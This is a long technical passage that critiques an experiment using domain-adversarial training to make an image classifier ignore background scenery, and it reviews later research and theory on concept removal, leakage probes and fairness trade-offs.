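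This standard differs from distribution matching, which rescales a model's scores afterwards so that the outcomes meet a statistical definition of fairness. A rescaled model can still represent and use the forbidden concept, which an agnostic model cannot do.

The definition does not specify which images it applies to. It is easy to interpret on photographs of empty scenes, but on photographs of animals it conflicts with classifying them correctly. Suppose the background matches the species in 90% of the photographs and the classifier names 92% of the animals correctly. Both must be true of at least 82% of the photographs, so anyone could predict the background with at least 82% accuracy by reading "killer whale" as "coast" and "jaguar" as "forest". This holds even for a classifier that uses only the animal's body, so a classifier can use the right evidence and still fail the definition.

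In their conclusion, Jia and colleagues instead call a model agnostic if they can show that it never uses the concept to make its decisions. The classifier that looks only at bodies would meet this definition. Their experiment doesn't fully test either definition.

### The photographs and the network

The training set had 15,048 photographs. ImageNet supplied 2,524 of each species, and Places, a large collection labelled by type of place, supplied 5,000 of forest paths and 5,000 of coasts. Jia and colleagues held back another 50 photographs from each of the four categories for testing, so every accuracy they report for animals or for scenes is measured on 100 images. They enlarged the training set with mirror images and crops of 224 by 224 pixels.

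The network is a simplified version of VGG, an older standard design. Its extractor has five convolutional layers, which slide three-by-three filters across the image and record how strongly each patch matches. The layers have 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 filters. After each layer, a pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. If each pooling step halves the height and width, as in VGG, a crop becomes a seven-by-seven grid with 512 numbers per cell, or about 25,000 features.

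The label predictor and the concept branch each had four fully connected layers of 1,024 units, in which every unit received input from all the units in the previous layer. At each training step, the software switched off a random half of these units to discourage memorisation. The networks started from random weights, so everything they learned about animals came from about 5,000 photographs. Training lasted ten passes through the data, in batches of 32.

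### What ordinary training learned

Jia and colleagues first trained two separate networks without a concept branch, one only on animals and one only on scenes. They then tested both networks on both sets of held-back photographs (accuracy in per cent):

| Network trained on | Animal photographs | Scene photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 92 | 79 |
| Scenes | 88 | 91 |

The animal network can output only "jaguar" or "killer whale", even when the photograph shows an empty beach. Scoring it on scenes requires pairing each animal with a habitat, so that "killer whale" counts as correct for a coast and "jaguar" for a forest path. The scene network's outputs can be converted to animal labels in the same way.

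With this pairing, the animal network classified 79 of the 100 scenes correctly, although none of its training images came from the scene collection. Its features must therefore have contained some information about scenery, which usually determined the network's answer when there was no animal in the picture. That information could have been as simple as overall colour, rather than anything as specific as "coast". Seas and forests differ a great deal in colour, so colour alone might be enough to classify many of the scenes in these four categories.

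The 79% doesn't show how much the background mattered when an animal was visible. A network could, for example, compute a score by adding 4 for a whale's body or subtracting 4 for a jaguar's, and adding 0.5 for sea or subtracting 0.5 for forest. It would answer "killer whale" when the total is positive and "jaguar" when it is negative. This network gets every empty scene right, because only the background contributes to the score. Yet a whale pasted into a forest still scores 3.5 and a jaguar on a beach scores −3.5, so the background never changes the answer when an animal is visible. The real network may have relied on the background far more than this, but a test on empty scenes can't show whether it did.

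The 88% in the bottom row mainly measures how closely species and habitat go together in these photographs. The scene network had never learned what a jaguar looks like, so it must have used the surroundings, or something about the animals that resembles their surroundings, such as their colour. It still classified only four fewer of the 100 test photographs correctly than the network trained on animals. These photographs can therefore barely distinguish a network that recognises animals from one that recognises habitats, which becomes a problem when the same photographs are used to judge the DANN.

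### Adding the concept branch

For the main experiment, Jia and colleagues trained the three-part network on animals and scenes together. They varied the trade-off weight α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results. The other settings were the same as in the first experiment, except that the initial learning rate was 0.001 instead of 0.01.

Accuracy on the animals fell as α rose. When the scene branch was close to random guessing, the label predictor got 64% of the animals right. Jia and colleagues call this fall "exactly what we expect", because a classifier that had relied on the background should do worse without it.

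With only 100 test photographs, 64% has a standard error of about 4.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 55 to 73%. Averaging over ten training runs reduces the random variation from training, but not from the choice of test images if all ten runs used the same ones. The fall from about 90% is still far too large to be explained by sampling error. The finding about the scene branch is less certain, because a branch that would classify 60% of all such scenes correctly, well above chance, has about an 18% probability of scoring 55% or less on a sample of 100.

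From an α of 0.8 upwards, accuracy rose again on both the animal and the scene photographs. Jia and colleagues could not explain this and called for further theoretical and experimental work. This result fits poorly with their recommendation that α should ideally reach 1, since the strongest penalty did not remove the most information.

Their formula drops the label loss when α is 1, so the label predictor's accuracy should stay near 50% at that setting. If accuracy did keep rising up to that point, the experiment probably departed from the formula and used the trade-off weight to scale only the gradients that reached the extractor, as in Ganin and colleagues' version. The label predictor would then have trained on the full label loss, using whatever features it received.

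One possible cause of the rise is that plain reversal rewards the extractor for making the branch wrong. Raff and Sylvester (2018) describe a related problem in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, which proposed a very similar use of gradient reversal a month after Jia and colleagues, to keep attributes such as gender out of a network's decisions. They warn that a network penalized directly for predicting the attribute correctly could keep an excellent internal representation of it and "throw the game" by flipping the answer near the end. Gradient reversal makes this harder, because the branch keeps learning and can flip the answer back. But if the extractor changes faster than the branch, the features could carry plenty of scene information that the label predictor can use while the branch temporarily gets the scene wrong. The rise may also come from the circling seen in the two-cue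 example. This experiment has not tested either explanation.

### Heat maps of whales and jaguars

Jia and colleagues also made heat maps for networks trained with an α of 0 and of 0.8, the values that gave the highest and lowest accuracy. The maps mark where in an image the shared features responded most strongly. The researchers showed three photographs of each animal.

For the killer whales, the strongest responses were in the background at α = 0 and on the whale's body at α = 0.8. For the jaguars, the responses were spread widely across the image, with some sign of a stronger response on the body. Jia and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the coast photographs closely match the water around the whales, whereas jaguars sometimes appear outside the jungle and their surroundings look less like forest paths. This is plausible, but separate accuracies for the two species,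 or a second experiment with scenes closer to the jaguars' surroundings, would have helped to check it.

Jia and colleagues chose these six photographs because their two maps had the lowest correlation, meaning that the maps had changed most. Any two networks will differ on some images, even if only the random starting weights differed in training, so picking the largest differences makes the change look bigger than it typically is. The selection doesn't favour changes towards the animal, though. If each map were equally likely to move towards the body or away from it, all three whale maps would move towards it one time in eight, so this result is only weak evidence for the method.

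A fairer measure would be the share of the response that falls inside an outline of the animal, averaged over all the test photographs and all ten training runs. This would still describe the shared features and not the decision, since the label predictor may give little weight to a strong response. The grid is also coarse, at about seven by seven cells, so a response "on the whale" may include a lot of the water next to it.

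The maps are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. A black-and-white whale looks very little like a spotted cat, so if the network at α = 0.8 had learned to recognise whales by their bodies, it should have made few mistakes. It got about a third of the photographs wrong. Perhaps it used the right part of the image without having learned much about what the animal looks like.

### Did the network decide for the right reasons?

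A network that classifies images by the animal should give the same answer when only the background changes. Jia and colleagues did not test this. Their test photographs came from the same ImageNet categories as the training photographs, so the whales were at sea there too, and a network that detected only water could label all 50 test whales correctly. They could have tested this directly by pasting the whales into forests and the jaguars onto coasts. To control for the effects of editing, they could also have pasted each animal into another photograph of its usual habitat.

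Instead, they offer indirect evidence that the branch failed and accuracy fell. Even if we take the branch's failure at face value, it concerned scene photographs, and the extractor may encode the background behind an animal differently. Their explanation of the jaguar maps supports this worry. If forest paths are a poor match for the places where jaguars appear, the branch's failure to recognise forest paths is weak evidence that the features no longer encode the jaguars' surroundings. And because there are only two animals to choose from, one remaining cue is enough to tell them apart. A network that can no longer detect water but can still detect foliage can classify images with leaves as jaguars and the rest as killer whales.

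Accuracy may have fallen because the background was removed, which is plausible because habitat alone was enough for 88% accuracy in the first experiment. It may also have fallen because the features were damaged more generally, since the extractor uses the same edges, colours and textures to represent scenes and animals. For example, a filter that responds to smooth grey surfaces may help to identify both the sea and a wet whale. If training removes that filter because it helps the branch, the extractor also loses some information about the whale.

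A third cause could be weaker training on the animals. With α at 0.8, the formula multiplies the label loss by 0.2, and the learning rate was already a tenth of its value in the first experiment. At the start of training, the animal labels therefore had one-fiftieth of their earlier effect on the extractor's steps, while the number of passes through the data stayed at ten. This can't be the only cause, because accuracy rose again at higher values of α, where the labels had even less effect. But the difference in training makes the 92% from the first experiment a flawed baseline. The network trained with an α of 0 is a better one, although the labels still had five times as much effect there as at 0.8.

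Fairly simple controls could separate these causes. Training with the same reduced weight on the label loss but no concept branch would measure the effect of weaker training. Replacing coasts and forests with an unrelated pair, such as kitchens and offices, would measure general damage. If accuracy fell just as far, the loss of scenery could not be the reason. Training and testing a network on animals with the background blanked out would show roughly what accuracy to expect from bodies alone. If that were also about 64%, the case for the method would be much stronger.

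Without such controls, lower accuracy is not in itself a success. If the DANN had kept 92% accuracy while the branch performed at chance, that would have looked like an even better result. Since both outcomes fit the claim, the accuracy figure does little to support it.

The paper also does not explain how the animal photographs were given the concept labels that the formula requires. If each photograph was labelled with its species' habitat, the branch was learning a copy of the animal label. The reversal layer would then have trained the extractor to stop recognising animals, and the fall in accuracy would follow directly from the objective. If the branch instead learned to separate animal photographs from scene photographs, as the original DANN separates source from target, its failure would not be evidence about coasts and forests. The description of the experiment suggests a third arrangement,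 in which only the scene photographs contributed to the concept loss. That is the most sensible design, but it doesn't match the formula.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They describe the jaguar maps as less clear, say that the match between scene photographs and real backgrounds matters, and leave the rise in accuracy as an open problem. They also restrict their claim to a small set of concepts that sample images can illustrate. Their statement that the network decides for the right reasons includes none of these qualifications. AIhub's *Fairness in artificial intelligence* (2020), an account of the Bristol team's work, repeated that statement without new evidence and suggested that the same approach could keep unwanted information out of decisions about people.

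### Later experiments with similar designs

Nobody appears to have published a replication with the same animals and scenes. The closest follow-up in time came three months later, when Alvi and colleagues tried their confusion loss on faces. They trained a gender classifier on photographs of actors in which all the women were 30 or younger and all the men 40 or older. They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women at every age, the kind of test the earlier experiment lacked. Ordinary training gave 70% accuracy, and removing age from the features raised it to 86%. With the ages swapped, so that the women were older, accuracy rose from 62% to 82%.

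General damage is an unlikely explanation for these gains, because it would lower accuracy on the balanced test too. The gains are better evidence that removing a concept can make a classifier rely on something more useful, although age is not a background and the training loss was different. Alvi and colleagues also started with a network already trained on a large collection of faces and kept its convolutional layers fixed, so their extractor could not lose its basic visual filters as a small network trained from scratch might. When they trained an age classifier on actors with a milder imbalance and removed gender, accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.1%.

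Removal was not always complete. In a further experiment, they tried to remove three concepts at once from each of four classifiers. The accuracy of predicting gender from the age classifier's features fell from 99% to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. For a classifier of head direction, accuracy on ancestral origin fell from 88% to 39%, where guessing gives 25%. In nine of the twelve cases, accuracy ended up within five percentage points of chance. Under Jia and colleagues' strict definition, a model is not agnostic to a concept if its features still predict that concept clearly above chance, however large the improvement.

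Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, tested a setup closer to using separate scene photographs. They put stripes behind handwritten digits and varied the angle with the digit, so that a network could classify the images by their stripes and ignore the digits. The test digits had no stripes. To define the concept, they used either digits with and without stripes or, in a harder version, letters with and without stripes. In the harder version, the training images included no plain digits, just as Jia and colleagues' included no whales away from the sea. Accuracy was only about three points lower with the letters, so a concept learned from one set of images can carry over to another. However, stripes on letters look almost the same as stripes on digits, while forest paths look less like the places where jaguars turn up.

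Their adversary differs from a DANN's. They fit a linear classifier, a simple weighted sum, to predict the concept from the features, and train the network so that the weights of the best such classifier shrink towards zero. They can also attach adversaries to several layers at once. With one adversary near the end of the network, two designs reached up to 98% on plain digits, but a third, whose middle layers were much wider than its later ones, reached only 84%. Adding an adversary at its widest layer raised that to about 98%. Klochkov and colleagues speculate that squeezing many numbers into few mixes the concept with other features, so that removing the concept damages those features. Jia and colleagues' extractor also narrows sharply. If its pooling follows VGG, it goes from about 800,000 numbers after the first layer to about 25,000 after the fifth, where they attached their only branch.

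The method did badly on photographs with real backgrounds. For Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Klochkov and colleagues took their concept images from a part of the dataset in which bird type and background are not linked. Worst-group accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training. They took that baseline from another study, and it is well above the 74.9% that Roder and Schweighofer measured, so comparing Waterbirds figures from different papers requires care. The method helped on celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair without relying on gender, and raised worst-group accuracy from 79.7% to 83.9%.

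They suggest that low-level features, such as those of a water background, are deeply embedded in the network and hard to remove. That may be true, but if the features had only resisted removal, accuracy would have stayed close to that of ordinary training. Instead, it fell by 17 points in the worst group, which suggests that training removed something the network needed to recognise the birds. The same could have happened with the jaguars and whales.

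## What theory says adversarial removal can guarantee

Jia and colleagues' definition of an agnostic model covers every algorithm that could try to predict the concept from the features. But the extractor is trained against only one concept branch, which has a fixed size and limited training time. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the H-divergence, the measure behind the original DANN, depends heavily on which classifiers are considered. It is always zero if the set contains only classifiers that give the same answer for every image, but if the set contains every possible classifier, it is zero only when the two kinds of image have identical feature distributions. A real branch falls between these extremes, so a drop to chance accuracy shows only that this branch, trained in this way, could not predict the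 concept from the features.

### Exact removal for linear classifiers

An exact guarantee does exist for linear classifiers, which base their answer on a weighted sum of the features. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing a concept from the features of a network that has already been trained:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W(x-\mu).$$

Here *x* is the list of features for one image and μ is the average list. The matrix *W* rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread. For a concept with two values, such as coast and forest, *P* selects the direction in which the two averages differ. The formula removes that direction, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Coast and forest photographs then have the same average features, and no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the features.

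A feature can have the same average for two scenes and still reveal which scene an image shows. Suppose a feature is 0 for every forest and either 2 or −2, equally often, for coasts. Both averages are 0, so a logistic classifier can't use this feature to reduce its loss, but squaring the feature separates the scenes perfectly. Even a cutoff at 1 would classify 75% of the images correctly. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers the loss and not the accuracy of every cutoff. Jia and colleagues' label predictor had four layers, so it could have used a feature like this.

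The guarantee also holds only for the images used to compute the formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to celebrity faces, using features from four large image models. It measured performance by AUROC, which is how well a classifier ranks images with an attribute above images without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On new images, linear classifiers scored about 0.54 to 0.55 after removal, while the small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

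Removal that defeats every algorithm requires zero mutual information between features and concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit on how much other information can then remain. If *X* stands for the original features, *Z* for the new ones and *A* for the concept,

$$I(Z;X) \le H(X \mid A).$$

If the original features carry ten bits of information and the scene accounts for one of them, at most nine can remain after the scene is removed. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible feature lists and that no list occurs with two different values of the concept being removed, which here is the scene. Even then, some data may not allow all nine bits to be kept. In practice, stronger removal tends to lose more of the other information. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) keeps a chosen number of dimensions, and the concept becomes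 steadily harder to recover as that number falls.

Losing one bit out of ten sounds cheap, but it may be the bit that separates whales from jaguars.

### When the context predicts the label

Take again the classifier that names 92% of the animals correctly on photographs where the background matches the species 90% of the time, and suppose that half of them show the sea and half show forest. Reading its answers as backgrounds works at least 82% of the time. If its errors are unrelated to the background, it works

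$$0.9 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times 0.08 = 83.6\%$$

of the time. The first product covers photographs where the background matches and the prediction is correct. The second covers those where neither is true, so the two mismatches cancel out. The concept branch receives the same features as the label predictor, so a capable branch should reach at least 83.6%. If it is at chance on such photographs, either the features have lost information about the label or the branch is weak.

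Making features independent of the background limits a classifier's accuracy when the background is correlated with the label. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs taken at sea show whales, as do 10 of 100 taken in forests. If the features are independent of the background, the classifier must answer "whale" equally often in both sets, say *r* times out of 100. It then makes at least |90 − *r*| mistakes at sea and at least |*r* − 10| in the forests. These add up to at least 80 for any *r*, so the classifier can label at most 60% of the 200 photographs correctly.

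The 64% animal accuracy in the first experiment is close to this ceiling, but that may be a coincidence. The ceiling applies when the features are independent of the background in the animal photographs, whereas Jia and colleagues' branch performed near chance on empty scenes.

Zhao and colleagues proved a more general bound, for domain adaptation with two labels. With *S* and *T* for the source and target domains, *Y* for the label and *Z* for the features, the two error rates satisfy

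$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\right)^2,$$

as long as the first distance is at least as large as the second. The Jensen–Shannon distance *d_JS* is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The more the two domains differ in their label proportions, and the more alike training makes their features, the larger the combined error must be. To apply this to a protected concept, we can treat the sea photographs as one domain and the forest photographs as the other. The label proportions above are then about 0.73 apart. With identical features, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.27, which is weaker than the 0.8 from the count above. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. Its advantage is that it also covers features that are only partly aligned.

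They also trained a DANN to transfer between three collections of digits with different label proportions. In four such transfers, accuracy on the target images rose within ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source images kept improving. One would expect this decline from the bound, although other effects of long training could look similar. The bound doesn't rule out useful gains, since Ganin and colleagues' DANN did much better than no adaptation on one of the same transfers.

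Alignment can fail even when label proportions are equal, because it can match source cats with target dogs. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source images are points spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target images are points between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" classifies both domains perfectly. But an extractor that adds 1 to the source points and subtracts 1 from the target points makes the domains indistinguishable and gives every shared position opposite labels, so any classifier that is right about a position in one domain is wrong about it in the other.

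This can happen because the target images have no labels. The label loss will expose the problem if developers have labelled whales both at sea and in forests, but not if every labelled whale is at sea. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, describe this as a gap between DANN's theory and its algorithm. A classifier that does well in both domains may exist for the original images but not for the features, and it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

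### How removal can create a dependence on context

To reach 60% accuracy on the 200 photographs with *r* = 50, the classifier must recognise all ten whales in forests but only 50 of the 90 at sea. Its answers are independent of the background overall, but whether it recognises a whale depends heavily on where the whale is. If it recognised each animal at the same rate in both places, it could answer "whale" equally often at sea and in forests only by giving that answer as often for jaguars as for whales, which would reduce its accuracy to 50%.

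He and colleagues prove a result that applies to any method for making features independent of a concept. If the label and the concept are associated, any score computed from such features that carries information about the label must depend on the concept among images with the same label.

Exact linear removal equalises the average score across backgrounds. Suppose a whale scores ten points higher than a jaguar on the same background, and whales make up 90% of the sea photographs and 10% of the forest photographs, with jaguars making up the rest. If the background had no effect on the score, the sea photographs would average eight points more than the forest ones. A sea background therefore has to lower the score by eight points relative to a forest one. A whale at sea then scores only two points more than a jaguar in a forest.

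He and colleagues found this pattern in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was a collapsed lung and the concept was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. Using features from a model trained on chest X-rays, a linear classifier scored 0.907 for detecting collapsed lungs before the tube concept was removed and 0.731 afterwards. It detected treated cases more easily than untreated ones before removal, but less easily afterwards. A small neural network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the lungs remained in nonlinear form.

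The agnostic standard has a serious problem when context and label are correlated in the photographs. A classifier that recognises animals by their bodies fails the standard, and any classifier that does better than chance can meet it only by treating the same animal differently on different backgrounds. Being "right for the right reason" seems instead to require that the features carry no information about the background beyond what the species implies.

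Some linear methods are designed to remove the concept while preserving information about the label. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, remove the same direction as LEACE but choose the rest of the transformation so that the features keep their covariance with the label. They also prove that if developers then retrain a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), its predictions are identical to those after LEACE. The choice of transformation matters when developers use such a penalty or keep the old classifier. It can't resolve the conflict that He and colleagues describe, because that conflict comes from requiring independence across all the images.

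### A concept that survives without helping the branch

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show another way adversarial training can fail. Their theorem assumes conditions that favor the method. A frozen encoder has already split its features into those that come from the concept and those that matter for the label, and each group predicts its own target perfectly. Training adjusts one linear layer on top of the encoder, which feeds a linear label predictor and a linear concept branch.

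The remaining assumptions concern the margin, the distance between a classifier's decision boundary and the nearest examples. Kumar and colleagues assume that training maximizes the margin. A linear classifier also approaches the largest margin if it trains long enough with the usual loss on classes that a straight line can separate. They also assume that label and concept are correlated in the examples nearest the boundary, which are the hardest to classify.

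Under these conditions, they prove that a layer can keep some of the concept and still give the branch exactly the same accuracy as a clean layer, while giving the label predictor a larger margin. With further assumptions about how well the concept predicts the label in the hardest examples, this layer also has a lower combined adversarial loss than the clean one.

Their illustration has a profession feature and a gender feature, which the layer combines into a single number. Using only the profession feature gives 100% accuracy on profession and 50% on gender. Adding some of the gender feature leaves both accuracies unchanged but increases the margin for profession.

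A made-up numerical example with six photographs shows the same effect. The object score is positive for whales and negative for jaguars, and it is closer to zero when the animal is blurred. The background score is 1 for sea and −1 for forest. The clean feature is the object score alone, and the mixed feature is 0.8 times the object score plus 0.6 times the background score.

| Photograph | Object score | Background score | Clean feature | Mixed feature |
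|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear whale at sea | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Clear whale in forest | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Blurred whale at sea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Blurred jaguar in forest | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Clear jaguar at sea | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.8 |
| Clear jaguar in forest | −3 | −1 | −3 | −3.0 |

Both features identify all six animals with a boundary at zero, but the margin is 1.0 for the clean feature and 1.4 for the mixed one. A branch that can only choose a cutoff gets at most four of the six backgrounds right with either feature. For the clean feature, the limit is four because species and background match in four of the photographs. So the branch's accuracy is no reason to choose the clean feature, and the larger margin is a reason to choose the mixed one.

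Each photograph has its own value of the mixed feature, so a more flexible branch that can learn several cutoffs could identify all six backgrounds from it, compared with four from the clean feature. The theorem doesn't cover branches with more than one layer, which DANNs usually have, or an extractor that keeps changing during training. It also shows only that a bad solution exists and can look better than the clean one, not that training will find it.

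### Experiments on text

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the problem appears without these assumptions by training classifiers on four text datasets. In one, the task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another without relying on negation words such as "never". Two contained tweets, with the writer's gender or race as the concept. The fourth was artificial, with sentence length as the concept. They varied how often label and concept agreed, from 50% upwards, and chose the strength of the adversarial method that removed the concept best.

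They measured reliance on the concept with a spuriousness score. The score uses the minority groups, where the usual correlation fails, such as whales in forests and jaguars at sea. If *A*(*f*) is the accuracy of classifier *f* on those groups and *A*(*f**) that of a clean classifier, the score is

$$\psi(f) = \left|1 - \frac{A(f)}{A(f^*)}\right|.$$

A classifier scores 0.25 if its accuracy is 60% and a clean classifier's is 80%. The clean classifier was approximated by training on examples with only one value of the concept, so that the concept could not help predict the label.

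On the contradiction task, adversarial training lowered the score at every level of correlation but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on either tweet dataset. On the artificial text, ordinary training scored zero and adversarial training did worse. The branch's accuracy on the contradiction task stopped falling at a higher level when the correlation was stronger, as the 83.6% calculation would suggest. Kumar and colleagues warn that reaching such a level doesn't prove the concept is gone, because features with and without it can give the same accuracy.

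In their most worrying test, they started with a classifier that was already clean. Its spuriousness score was low for the first six iterations, then rose once adversarial training began, however strongly the concept and label were correlated. Their conclusion that the method made a clean classifier use the concept is plausible, but the score would also rise if training damaged the features in general, since that would lower accuracy on the minority groups too. On the artificial text, they could check the score by changing the concept directly and watching the predictions, and the two measures agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.83), but they had no such check for the contradiction task.

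They found a similar problem with a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe for the concept and removes the direction the probe uses. They prove that such a probe may also use the label's features, even when the concept's own features would be enough. When they kept applying the method to clean classifiers on the contradiction task, accuracy fell to random guessing at every level of correlation except 50%. Stopping early could still leave a classifier worse than if the method had not been used. On the artificial text with 80% agreement, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing the concept already moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

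None of these experiments used images, so they don't show how often a DANN trained on photographs fails in this way. They do provide a useful test for any removal method, which should not make a classifier start relying on the unwanted feature if it didn't before.

### The hidden data effect

In *Maximal Domain Independent Representations Improve Transfer Learning*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2023) describe a failure they call the hidden data effect. Suppose the source images show wolves in snow and dogs on grass, while the target images all come from a search for animals in winter. The label loss rewards a snow feature because it separates the source animals, but the domain branch penalises that feature if snow is more common in the target images. An extractor can satisfy both by giving target images random "snow" values in the same proportions as the source. It then also has to discard any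 real evidence about the animal, because that evidence might contradict the random values and reveal that the image is from the target domain.

To test how much a shortcut hurts, Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the source images, they kept only the red or the blue part of the colour and made the choice depend on the class to a varying degree, which they call the bias. At 100% bias, five classes were always red and the other five always blue. In the target images they kept only green. The table gives accuracy on the target images in per cent:

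| Bias in the source images | DANN | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7 | 70.4 |
| 40% | 61.0 | 69.8 |
| 80% | 52.2 | 68.2 |
| 90% | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| 100% | 29.1 | 34.2 |

The method must also reconstruct each image from its features and a small extra list of domain-specific information. This makes it harder to invent values or discard evidence. The method worked well until the shortcut became perfect. A few labelled target images then helped considerably.

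DANN was still far better than ordinary training, whose accuracy was 10% at every level, no better than guessing. DANN's decline shows that a shortcut in the source images makes alignment less useful, but Li and colleagues did not check whether the features contained the random values that their explanation predicts.

Something similar could happen with separate scene photographs. If the extractor can distinguish empty scenes from photographs of animals, it could scramble the scenery only in the empty scenes. The branch would then do no better than chance at telling coasts from forests, while the label predictor continued to use the sea behind the whales.

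### Possible repairs

When the adversarial branch is given the true label, removing background information no longer conflicts with accuracy, because features now meet the goal if they reveal nothing about the background beyond what the species implies.

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020). If the features of each class have exactly the same distribution in both domains, a classifier's error rates in the two domains add up to at most twice its source-domain error rate on the class it classifies worst. With such features, if a classifier misses no more than 5% of either species at sea, its error rates at sea and in forests add up to at most 10%.

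In domain adaptation, the target labels are missing, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the class proportions from the classifier's predictions and reweight the source images to match. In the example above, each jaguar at sea would get a weight of nine and each whale a weight of one-ninth. Developers removing a background usually know the labels and can count the images in each class, but they need examples of every class on every background. Giving the branch the network's own predictions in place of the true labels isn't enough, because Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that a version of Zhao and colleagues' bound still applies.

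He and colleagues tried the linear equivalent on the chest X-rays, removing the tube separately among images with and without a collapsed lung. The linear classifier then scored 0.865 instead of 0.731. A neural network could still detect tubes within each group about as well as after ordinary linear removal. The method also depends heavily on exceptions, which were scarce here. Only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung were available for learning the direction to remove in the group without a collapsed lung. On the celebrity faces, the gain appeared only where label and concept were strongly associated.

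Balancing the data so that each species appears equally often on each background lowers the 83.6% to 50%, and a classifier can then be accurate even if its features contain no information about the background. But balancing by discarding images can remove most of the data. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and only 56 show waterbirds on land, so four equal groups would use 224 images. Giving the rare images more weight keeps the rest, but each waterbird on land would then count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land, and the network could memorise those 56 images.

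Even when the data is balanced and the branch performs at chance, the features may still help recover the concept. He and colleagues give the example of a feature that records only whether label and concept match. On balanced data, this feature reveals neither by itself, but it reveals the concept to anyone who knows the label. This is less of a worry for an accurate classifier, because its features also reveal the label, and a strong branch could combine the two to recover the concept.

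Kumar and colleagues' theorem depends on the hard images, which may be unbalanced across backgrounds even when the totals are equal. For example, a dataset could contain as many whales in forests as at sea, with every blurred whale at sea.

The table of six photographs lacks two cases that would break the correlation, a blurred whale in a forest and a blurred jaguar at sea. Adding them leaves the clean feature's margin at 1.0 but cuts the mixed feature's from 1.4 to 0.2, so the label loss alone now favours the clean feature.

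Kumar and colleagues suggest making such examples in pairs that differ only in the concept and training the network to give both the same features. For backgrounds, each pair would show the same animal in front of different scenes. The pairs have to cover every aspect of the concept that the classifier might use, and cutting and pasting leaves traces in the images. Developers who can make good pairs may have little need for a concept branch, since training on randomly swapped backgrounds almost closed the BG-gap without one.

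Jia and colleagues also avoid the conflict by using separate photographs of scenes, because an empty beach has no species to identify. But the theorems then apply only to those scene photographs, and the extractor may encode the sea behind a whale differently from the sea in an empty scene.

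## Whether the concept can still be read from the features

When their scene branch failed to predict the scene, Jia and colleagues took this as a sign that the features no longer contained information about it. A more direct test is to freeze the trained network and train a probe to predict the concept from its features. The probe's accuracy on held-out images is called the leakage. Researchers can also train a probe on the network's outputs to measure how much the predictions reveal about the concept.

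The training branch's accuracy is too lenient a test of whether the scene has been removed, because the extractor was trained to make that particular branch fail. The extractor can encode the scene in features the branch isn't currently using, then move it to others once the branch starts using those. A probe avoids this problem because the features stay fixed while it is trained.

The probe's accuracy should be compared with chance only if the label doesn't help predict the concept. In the earlier whale example, the classifier's answers alone predicted the background 83.6% of the time, so a probe that scores 83% there may have detected only the species. Researchers can avoid this by giving the probe data in which every combination of label and concept is equally common, or by measuring how well the labels alone predict the concept and subtracting that from the probe's result.

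### Tweets that still revealed their writers

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, published two months after Jia and colleagues' paper, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) warned against trusting the branch. They trained networks to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The protected concept was the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimated from location and wording, so they largely reflect dialect. Every combination of label and concept was equally common, so the right benchmark is 50% accuracy.

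They then added a second branch with a gradient reversal layer. For sentiment and race, the branch ended at 49.0%, but a new probe of exactly the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. With about 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is only half a percentage point, so this is not luck. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the probe did better still, at 59.7%. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

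| Label and concept | Network trained on the concept itself | Probe, no adversary | Probe after adversarial training | Label accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the above-chance leakage of race from the sentiment network, but only about a sixth of the leakage of gender from the mention network.

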